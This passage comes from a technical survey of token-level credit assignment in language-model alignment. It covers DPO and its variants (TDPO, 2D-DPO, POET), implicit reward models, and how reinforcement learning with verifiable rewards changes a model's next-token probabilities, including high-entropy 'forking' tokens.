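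A second experiment concerned search. Some systems improve their answers by exploring several continuations and using a separate value network to pick the most promising one. By the equation above, the best model's probabilities already contain the soft values. Searching for the most probable text under that model should therefore find the same text as a search guided by the reward, the reference model's log-probabilities and the soft value.

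To test this, the team used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of only one. GPT-4 compared the summaries with the ones human labellers had preferred on 256 test prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10% to 15% over a single beam, about as much as other researchers had gained from search with a value network. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The team interprets this as over-optimization of an imperfect reward.

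The result is consistent with the theory but is a fairly weak test of it. Beam search can also help ordinary language models, and the plotted comparison covers only models trained with DPO. A larger gain from beam search after DPO than before it would have been better evidence that DPO had put useful values into the token probabilities.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. The loss still falls because the rejected responses become even less likely. For each pair, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' summed token log-ratios, so sums of −2 and −5 give the same loss as 1.5 and −1.5.

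Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a property of log-ratios. At any prefix, the average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference model equals −KL(p_ref‖p), which is zero if the models agree and negative otherwise. At the first token of the example, this average is 0.5 × 0.245 − 0.5 × 0.325 = −0.04. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-ratio on text typical of the reference model. Trainers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of it.

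In the team's summarization runs, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning. Without it, the log-ratios showed little overall trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero. If log-ratios are read as token scores, a negative score does not mean that a token made a response worse, since even tokens in good responses can have negative scores on average.

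### A divergence penalty for each token

Zeng and colleagues also began with single tokens but derived a different loss, token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO). In their objective, a token's value is the average reward when the reference model writes the rest of the response, whereas the soft value assumes that an improved model writes it. In the example, a is worth 0.8 and b 0.2 under the new objective, and the best probability for a is 0.65 instead of 0.64.

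The difference in numbers is tiny here, but it changes the formula. A token's advantage under the reference model is now

A = β · log-ratio + β · KL(p_ref‖p)

For a, this gives 0.256 + 0.044 = 0.30, the same advantage a had in the discussion of policy gradients. The log-ratio alone is slightly smaller.

The divergence differs from position to position, so it does not cancel when one compares two responses. This leaves an extra term in the loss:

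L = −log σ(u − δ), with δ = β · (summed KL over y_l − summed KL over y_w)

Zeng and colleagues noticed that DPO lets the model drift much further from the reference model on rejected responses than on preferred ones. The new term, δ, counteracts this drift, but in its unmodified form it also rewards a larger divergence on the preferred response. Their recommended version, TDPO₂, blocks the gradient from the preferred-response part of δ and multiplies δ by a constant α, which they set to 0.5 in most experiments. If u is 1 and δ is 0.6, the loss uses 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This raises the pair's weight in the update from 0.27 to 0.33, and an additional gradient pulls the model's probabilities back towards the reference model along the rejected response.

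The name "token-level direct preference optimization" can mislead, because people still label whole responses and every token's log-ratio still has the same weight in the loss. The new token-level part is the penalty, which takes into account the whole vocabulary at each position, not just the token in the text.

For the main comparison, the team trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured accuracy against the preferred responses in the test set, and diversity as the entropy over 25 generated responses.

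| Method | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| DPO with the KL divergence reversed (f-DPO) | 54.7% | 4.7 |
| TDPO₁ (original formula) | 60.1% | 4.7 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.9 |

The formula that follows from the derivation, TDPO₁, is only 0.7 points more accurate than DPO. Most of the gain in accuracy came with later changes that the team justifies on practical grounds, so it is little evidence about the token-level theory. Both versions increased diversity. In tests on film reviews with GPT-2 Large, both also reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence, and GPT-4 preferred TDPO₂'s answers to DPO's on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

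### Labels for each sentence

Another way to assign credit more finely is to collect more detailed labels. For *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score every sentence of the responses in an existing preference dataset for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity.

Their loss multiplies the log-ratios of all tokens in a sentence by a weighted average of the sentence's scores, which amounts to using a different β for each sentence. It also replaces the single comparison between two responses with several smaller ones. If the preferred response has five sentences and the rejected one has three, the method pairs the three best preferred sentences with the three worst rejected ones and applies a DPO loss to each pair. The remaining sentences stay in the prefix but are left out of the loss.

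The team, at Alibaba, tested the method on two instruction-tuned models. The table shows win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval's correction for length.

| Method | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.1 | 30.7 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 31.7 |
| TDPO | 25.9 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
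| Sentence scores for helpfulness only | 29.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 32.1 |

2D-DPO scores higher than DPO on every benchmark, but its lead on Arena-Hard is only about one point, and the 95% intervals there extend roughly two points in each direction. The improvement is modest at best, even though 2D-DPO used thousands of extra judgments from a strong model. 2D-DPO also changes both the labels, which are finer, and the way sentences are paired, so the improvement may not come from the labels alone.

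TDPO did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It scored 3.5 and 2.5 points below DPO on Arena-Hard, and on the Llama model it fell below the starting point, so a penalty for each token does not reliably beat plain DPO. The difference from the earlier results may be because Zeng and colleagues used much smaller models, or because every method here also included some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which might already limit the drift that TDPO is meant to prevent.

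Li and colleagues also looked at a DPO model's token scores on one response and called them noisy. Some high-scoring tokens belonged to good passages, but others belonged to bad ones, and the scores missed several good passages. One response is weak evidence that the scores are noisy, just as the altered summary is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### The importance of early tokens

A correct response-level label can give a model almost no signal about how to begin a response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two explanations of solar panels, one sensible and one about mystical energy from moonbeams. A model can learn a large difference between the complete responses while the log-ratios of their openings remain almost equal. But the model has to generate the opening first, and a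 bad opening affects everything that follows.

The team tested how early two responses diverge in quality. They took 1,000 preference pairs, cut the responses at various lengths, let a model finish them and scored the results with a reward model. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses appeared early, then grew more and more slowly. However, the first few tokens account for only a small part of the long sum in the DPO loss.

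Their remedy, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and train as usual. In theory, training on prefixes leads to the same best model as training on full responses if the labels reflect the reward so far plus the soft value of each prefix. Nobody has such labels, so POET reuses the original ones. When the researchers let a model complete the shortened responses, the ranking stayed the same in 91% to 99% of pairs.

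| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with POET | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The gains on base models are large for such a simple change, and the Mistral model improved even when the team kept only the first quarter of the equalized text (23.5 on AlpacaEval 2). However, the Llama Instruct model's Arena-Hard score fell by 7 points.

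It is less clear that focusing on early tokens explains the gains. POET also removes differences in length, which matter in DPO because a longer response adds more terms to the sum. SamPO, an older method, reduces the effect of length by counting a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the response. It raised the Mistral model's score from 12.9 to 22.4, most of the way to POET's 24.7. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1.

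The results for SimPO, a relative of DPO that already divides by length, support the original explanation better. Adding SamPO to SimPO made no real difference (19.6, compared with 20.0 for SimPO alone), while adding POET raised the score to 24.2. So early tokens should probably get more weight than they do, but with DPO itself, much of the benefit seems to come from fixing the length problem.

POET is well suited to safety training because a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer within the first few words. After training on pairs labelled for safety, the Mistral model responded safely to 82% of harmful requests with POET and 45% with DPO alone. Xiao and colleagues point out that POET is poorly suited to mathematical solutions, where the decisive token may be the last one.

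### Words or meaning?

DPO trains the sum of a response's log-ratios to rank responses, so this sum, called an implicit reward, should at least rank them correctly. An explicit reward model instead adds an output layer to the language model and computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole text. The two can use the same data, loss and starting model, but earlier studies had found that implicit rewards often rank new responses less accurately.

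Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness of implicit reward models to single tokens. Suppose people prefer the answer "yes" to the answer "no". Training an explicit reward model on this pair raises the score of any text whose internal representation resembles that of "yes", which probably includes "sure". An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact token. Because "sure" competes with "yes" for probability at the same position, training on the same pair can lower the implicit reward for "sure".

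The team proved a strict version of this for a simplified case in which responses are one token long and only the network's final layer learns. Training then raises the probability of "yes" relative to "no" but changes the probabilities of "sure" and "nope" by the same factor, so the implicit reward ranks those two no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the network represents their meanings well.

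With longer responses, accuracy can fall below chance. The researchers took statements that a model could agree or disagree with, wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still always correct, but the implicit ones were correct only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer particular sentences that express agreement, and also to favour disagreement when the responses were worded differently.

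The difference was smaller and less one-sided with more realistic data. The figures are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | the same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
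| Maths | from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to write good responses. This counts against a competing explanation, that implicit rewards are harder to learn because the same model must also be able to write good responses, which is often harder than recognizing them. The implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on how high that probability is. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, training could make correct answers a thousand times as likely, enough for the model to recognize them easily, and the model would still almost never produce one.

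They confirmed this with a puzzle in which a route through a network has to visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding a correct one is believed to be very hard. The implicit model told correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), but it never generated a correct route.

None of these tests scored single tokens. But the implicit reward is a sum of token scores, so if it favours the wrong paraphrase, at least some of those scores must reflect wording more than meaning. One would expect this kind of error from a loss that constrains only sums. The error also limits what we can conclude from the summaries of Reddit posts, because a model may give sensible scores to phrases it saw in training and misleading ones to their synonyms.

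Other evidence favors implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues discuss a proof by Im and Li that, under similar simplifying conditions, implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the responses stay the same. After training on general chat, implicit rewards also scored 10 points higher than explicit ones on maths and code. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted that DPO models do well on reasoning tasks in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Razin and colleagues do not know why implicit rewards do better on maths and code, and leave the question to future work.

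## At which tokens does a trained model differ from its base model?

A log-ratio covers only the token in the text. Researchers can look for the places where training changed the model by comparing all of the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. This works for any training method, because it needs only the base model and the trained model.

### One prefix, two models

Researchers generate a response with one of the two models, then run both models on it and record the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Both models have the same prefix at each position, so a difference there can't be caused by earlier differences in wording.

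Studies differ in which model writes the text and in how they measure the difference. The crudest measure is the rank of the trained model's first choice in the base model's list. KL divergence is finer, but it becomes infinite if one model rules out a token that the other might pick. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

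Suppose again that the trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.5 each. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the JS divergence is 0.10. Swapping the models doesn't change the divergence, which never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

### Chat models and their stock phrases

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always picking its most probable token (greedy decoding). The base model also ranked 77.7% of these tokens first, and it ranked another 14.5% second or third.

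The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In the main example, the base model also ranked the key answer, "Chihuahua", first, as it did most of the facts about the breed. The differences shrank as the responses went on. Two other chat models, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results.

Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. As further support, they showed that some base models matched or beat their tuned versions when given a fixed prompt with three example answers.

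Agreement between the base and chat models after the same prefix is weaker evidence that they behave alike than it may seem, because the base model predicts each token from everything the chat model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model continues with an answer, but on its own it might have repeated the question.

Comparing ranks also misses changes in confidence. For example, at each of ten positions, the base model might give its top token a probability of 0.6 and the trained model might give the same token 0.95. The token ranks first in both models, but when sampling from these probabilities, the base model picks all ten tokens 0.6% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time.

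### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the JS divergence to compare Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models that other teams had trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. The trained models wrote 32 responses to each problem of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the team compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities throughout these responses.

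On AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions had a divergence close to zero with DAPO, and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The DAPO model also improved more, solving 44.8% of the problems, compared with 25.5% for SimpleRL and 8.2% for the base model.

The exact shares depend on how the models sample. Meng and colleagues used a common setting, top-p 0.7, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 70%, and they computed most divergences after this cut. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99, both always pick it after the cut, so the divergence is zero. With the full probabilities, it would be about 0.08 (if one other token has the rest). The cut can also exaggerate a change that moves a token into or out of the set. However, most positions still had almost no divergence when the team used the full probabilities, and the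 pattern held for other models, including one from Mistral.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They found similar sparsity, with the top-ranked token differing between the base and trained models at only 1% to 4% of positions. Unlike Meng's team, they used text generated by the base model, so the sparsity does not depend on which model supplies the prefixes.

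One reason for the sparsity is the form of the policy gradient. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a companion to *Sparse but Critical* from the same Alibaba group, derives that the push from one sampled token on the scores from which the network computes its probabilities is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average push is about one twenty-fifth of what it would be if both had probability 0.5, for an advantage of the same size. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but that credit has little effect where one token already had nearly all the probability.

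The sparsity of the changes also depends on the clipping limits used in training. In a controlled comparison, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO twice, once with an upper limit of 1.28 on the probability ratio and once with a limit of 1.2. The tighter limit led to changes at fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

The team also compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on responses generated by its final version. The largest divergences grew fastest, so the change became more concentrated as training went on. The set of divergent positions became more similar to the final set gradually, then sharply near the end. Some of that late increase is inevitable because the last checkpoints are nearly identical to the final model.

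### Where the changes are

On average, divergence is highest at the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises a little at the end, though in single responses large divergences can occur anywhere. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Entropy may account for some of the pattern, since it is also higher at the beginning and end of responses, according to *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025).

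Numerals and mathematical operators mostly had low divergence, while function words and words that organise an argument were often among the divergent tokens. But a list of these words would be a poor guide to where training had an effect. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent divergent tokens, although the great majority of its occurrences had almost no divergence.

At divergent positions (JS divergence above 0.1), the trained model mostly picked tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

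| Trained model's first choice at divergent positions | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Also the base model's first choice | about 30% | about 30% |
| Among the base model's top three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Base probability below 0.01 | about 5% | almost none |

When the trained model's first choice differed from the base model's, it had been the base model's second or third choice roughly 70% of the time with DAPO and 85% with SimpleRL. Akgül and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH-500, where the trained model's new choice almost always came from the base model's top five. They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities.

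This conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because a response can be very unlikely even if each of its tokens is plausible. Suppose a solution requires the base model's second choice at 38 positions, each with a probability of 0.2. The base model would make all 38 choices about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem may be higher, because other solutions may be easier to reach. But the example shows that we can't tell from the ranks of single tokens whether the model could already solve a problem. Meng and colleagues are more careful, noting that the few promotions of unlikely tokens may matter and that the stronger model made more of them.

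### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

To check whether other fine-tuning also produces sparse changes, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 example solutions from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This changed many more positions than reinforcement learning had, by larger amounts and throughout the response. It also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three.

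Fine-tuning also changed the parameters more than reinforcement learning did. The team divided the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters by the sum of the absolute values of the old and new parameters. With the same amount of data and number of training steps, this ratio was 2.4 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 6.9 times as high in the 7-billion-parameter model.

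*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning and GRPO on the same maths problems and the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the team kept the correct ones. GRPO used only the known answers. The table shows average scores in percent, with the better of two fine-tuned models on maths.

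| Model | Maths | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The reinforcement learning model had a lower KL divergence from the base model than the fine-tuned model did, and the tokens it chose shifted fewer places relative to the base model's ranking. It was also better at maths, so it had not changed less just because it learned less. The tokens that shifted most were connectives such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also shifted many words with no obvious connection to the task.

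In both comparisons, either the reward or the source of the text could explain the difference. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, so it rarely reinforces a token with a probability of 0.001. A solution by another model may contain many such tokens, and fine-tuning on it raises the probability of each one. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions would separate the two explanations.

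### Swapping tokens between the models

Even a large divergence may have no effect on the answer, as when a model switches from "so" to "thus". Meng and colleagues tested this by having two models generate one response together, a method they call cross-sampling.

1. The base model is in charge of the response, and the trained model stands by.
2. At each position, both models compute their next-token probabilities from the text so far.
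3. If the JS divergence is above a threshold, which was 0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 and 0.08 for DAPO, the program samples the next token from the trained model. Otherwise it samples from the base model.
4. The token joins the text, and both models use the new prefix at the next position.
5. After a fixed number of interventions, the base model finishes the response alone.

In the reverse test, the trained model generates the response, but the base model supplies the tokens at divergent positions. The base model often samples the same token that the trained model would have. A replacement is therefore counted as effective only if it changes the token. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, there were about 75 replacements per response, but only 38 were effective.

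| Tokens inserted | Test | Effective replacements | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL into base | AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
| DAPO into base | AIME 2024 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL into base | AIME 2025 | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| DAPO into base | AIME 2025 | 230 | 6.47% | about 5% | over 33% |
| Base into SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
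| Base into DAPO | AIME 2024 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| Base into SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | under 4% |
| Base into DAPO | AIME 2025 | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

About 38 tokens per response from SimpleRL were enough to bring the base model to SimpleRL's level on AIME 2024, and about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to undo SimpleRL's gain. Most of these base-model tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with SimpleRL's.

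In one case the mixture scored over 14% on AIME 2025, higher than the trained model's 12.7%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's mistakes. But each score comes from 960 attempts at 30 problems and has a sampling error of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed interventions increased. The first few tokens from the trained model already helped, even though the base model wrote everything after them. These tokens seem to have put the response on a course that the base model could follow by itself.

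### What the swaps prove

Part of the result is true by construction. With a threshold of zero, the program would use the trained model wherever the two differ at all, and the mixture would behave exactly like the trained model. For a rule based on KL divergence with a threshold of ε, Meng and colleagues prove that

KL(mixture‖trained model) ≤ ε · (average number of positions without an intervention)

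By the chain rule, the divergence between whole responses is again a sum over positions. Positions with an intervention contribute nothing because their tokens come from the trained model. Every other position contributes at most ε.

So a low enough threshold must recover the trained model's accuracy, or the base model's in the reverse test. The experiment shows how many replacements this takes, and that the many small differences below the threshold contribute little to accuracy.

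In their experiment, Akgül and colleagues always used the most probable token, and replaced the base model's choice wherever the trained model's was different. The finished text is therefore the trained model's own response, word for word, so its score has to match "exactly", as they report. They also tried inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead, which did not help. This control shows that the choice of token matters, but a random token from the top 20 is often a bad one.

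In another control, Meng and colleagues took the replacements from the DAPO model but chose the positions at random. Accuracy rose much more slowly. This confirms that the positions matter, although most random replacements change nothing because the two models agree at most positions.

In cross-sampling, the program runs the trained model at every position to find where it disagrees with the base model. The trained model therefore determines when hints are given as well as what they contain, so cross-sampling also doesn't show that a base model needs only 38 hints.

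A small share of the tokens in a long response can still carry a lot of information. DAPO needed about 280 effective replacements per response. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which ten yes-or-no choices are enough to identify, so even 38 tokens from a better model could in principle convey it several times over. The replacements probably did not convey answers directly, since numerals were mostly among the tokens with low divergence. Still, the 4% of tokens replaced does not measure how much the better model contributed to the answer.

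Finally, the test measures the joint effect of all 280 replacements. Some may have been decisive and others irrelevant, and telling them apart would require rerunning the test with one token changed at a time.

### Do the changes follow the model's uncertainty?

Meng and colleagues found that the base model was usually confident at positions with low divergence. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model had been uncertain, but DAPO also changed many confident ones. In the controlled comparison of clipping limits, the looser limit led to more changes to confident predictions.

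*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* supports this with a variant of the swapping test that compares several rules for choosing which tokens the trained model replaces. On AIME 2024, choosing them by the divergence between the two models took fewer replacements to reach the trained model's accuracy than choosing them by entropy. Some useful changes must therefore lie outside the positions with the highest entropy.

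The rule based on the log-ratio needed the fewest replacements. The base model first sampled a token, and the program replaced it only if training had made that token much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough, compared with up to 30% for other rules. The log-ratio has an advantage because it takes into account which token was sampled. If training has moved the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, a rule based on divergence replaces the token every time, while one based on the log-ratio does so only when the base model has sampled the second token. Divergence and entropy don't depend on the sampled token, so this advantage does not affect the comparison between them.

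*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on the author's own training runs, reports a much tighter link with entropy. Verma had Qwen3-14B continue each of 32 maths prompts by 64 tokens with greedy decoding. For each of the 2,048 tokens, Verma compared the base model's entropy with the size of the log-ratio after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The Spearman correlation was 0.95, where 1 means that both measures rank the tokens in the same order. The half of the tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top tenth for 70.3%.

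Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes almost only the tokens where the model was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their four pairs of base and trained models, average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high where the top-ranked token changed as where it stayed the same. When they used the trained model's tokens wherever the base model's entropy was above a fixed level, one pair matched the trained model's score and the other three improved.

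These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose a model is confident at 80% of positions, and training changes 2% of those and 30% of the rest. Uncertain positions are then 15 times as likely to change, but about a fifth of the changed positions are still confident ones (1.6 of the 7.6 changed per 100). A correlation over all tokens reflects the difference in rates, while a chart of only the divergent positions shows the confident fifth.

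The measures also differ. Verma scored the base model's own first choices. A token with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, while one with 0.5 can gain up to 0.69. So when training strengthens these choices, the size of the change depends on entropy almost automatically. If training overturned a confident prediction, the change would still be large, but a few such cases among 2,048 tokens would hardly lower a rank correlation.

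The JS divergence can exceed the threshold at a confident position even when the model's top choice stays the same. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.95, the trained model gives it 0.6, and both give the rest to one other token. After the top-p cut, the divergence is 0.16, above the threshold of 0.1, though both models still rank the same token first. DAPO with the looser limit tends to raise entropy, so the model may only have become less certain about some of the "overridden" predictions.

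Differences in the texts and the training runs may matter as much. Verma looked only at the first 64 tokens of text by the base model, while Meng's team looked at complete responses by the trained model, which include the places where it departed from the base model. Verma's training run also changed the model much less. It raised the success rate on 30 maths problems by 2.1 percentage points, while DAPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 by more than 36. SimpleRL, which produced a smaller gain than DAPO, also changed mostly positions where the model was uncertain. Perhaps reinforcement learning first changes the choices the model was unsure about, and changes confident ones only when training goes on for longer or has looser limits. Only the effect of the limits has been tested in a controlled experiment so far, on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

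## Do high-entropy tokens carry most of reinforcement learning's effect on reasoning?

Reinforcement learning mostly changes a model's predictions where the model was uncertain, although some training runs also change many confident ones. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain, meaning those with the highest entropy. Their larger models improved more with this method than when trained on all tokens. They conclude that these tokens account for nearly all the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

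### Where the model is uncertain

The team, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, had Qwen3-8B solve the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. At 50.64% of them, the entropy was below 0.01, so the model gave one token a probability of more than 99.8%. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, slightly less than the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens.

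Wang and colleagues call the tokens at these positions forking tokens, because the response could easily have continued differently. The common tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

To test whether the forks matter, the researchers varied the sampling temperature. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The researchers used one temperature at positions with an entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else, and varied one at a time.

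Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising the temperature at other tokens could make the model write nonsense, and raising it at high-entropy tokens worked far better.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.9999 and 0.0001, which hardly affects the text. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09, so a slip that used to happen once in 100 tokens now happens once in 11. Few solutions that run to thousands of tokens would still be correct with so many slips. The loss of accuracy at low temperatures is more informative because it suggests that the model benefits from some randomness at the forks, though it does not show how many of the forks affect the answer.

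The team also checked whether training changes which tokens are forks. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and had the final model write 16 responses to each question in six maths benchmarks. Then they ran earlier checkpoints on the same text and marked the 20% of positions where each checkpoint had the highest entropy. The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of these positions, compared with 20% expected by chance. Most of the decline in overlap came in two drops, from 98.7% at step 112 to 93.0% at step 160, and from 93.0% at step 800 to 87.5% at step 864.

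Pretraining therefore seems to determine most of the positions where the model's entropy is high. But later training can change which token the model favors without changing the entropy, for example by changing the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues multiply each token's term in the DAPO loss by 1 if the token's entropy is in the top 20% of the batch and by 0 otherwise. They still divide the sum by the total number of tokens, as ordinary DAPO does, so in a batch of 1,000 tokens, 200 keep their usual weight of 0.001 and the other 800 have a weight of 0. The rewards, advantages and clipping limits stay the same. As in Selective Language Modeling, the ignored tokens remain in the prefix for later tokens.

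Because the threshold applies to the whole batch, the method also changes how much each response counts. If two responses have 500 tokens each, and the method selects 150 from one and 50 from the other, the first contributes three times as many tokens to the update. A comparison with ordinary DAPO therefore tests the combined effect of changing the weight of each response and choosing tokens within it.

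The researchers trained three base models on 17,000 maths problems and sampled 16 answers to every test question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Tokens in the update | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
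| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

The largest model gained 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. The middle one gained 5.21 and 4.79, and the smallest scored about the same. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens instead, its performance dropped substantially. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although it had trained only on maths.

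Each AIME score comes from 480 attempts at 30 problems, so sampling chance alone can change the difference between two scores by about three points. The largest model's gains are well above that, but the middle model's are less certain. Training runs with the same settings can also reach different scores, and the results don't include figures for this variation. The team reports that dropping the low-entropy tokens stabilized the largest model's training, so some of its lead may reflect instability in the run it was compared with.

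The models trained on the top 20% of tokens also wrote 24% to 60% more tokens per answer. As with the length-corrected version of GSPO, the extra reasoning could explain some of the gain even if the credit was no better. Longer responses helped the largest model, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5% to 68.1% when the team raised the response limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training.

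The only test outside the Qwen family used Llama-3.1-8B. The base model solved about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy then again did better than reinforcement learning on all tokens. But both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that they find this result less convincing.

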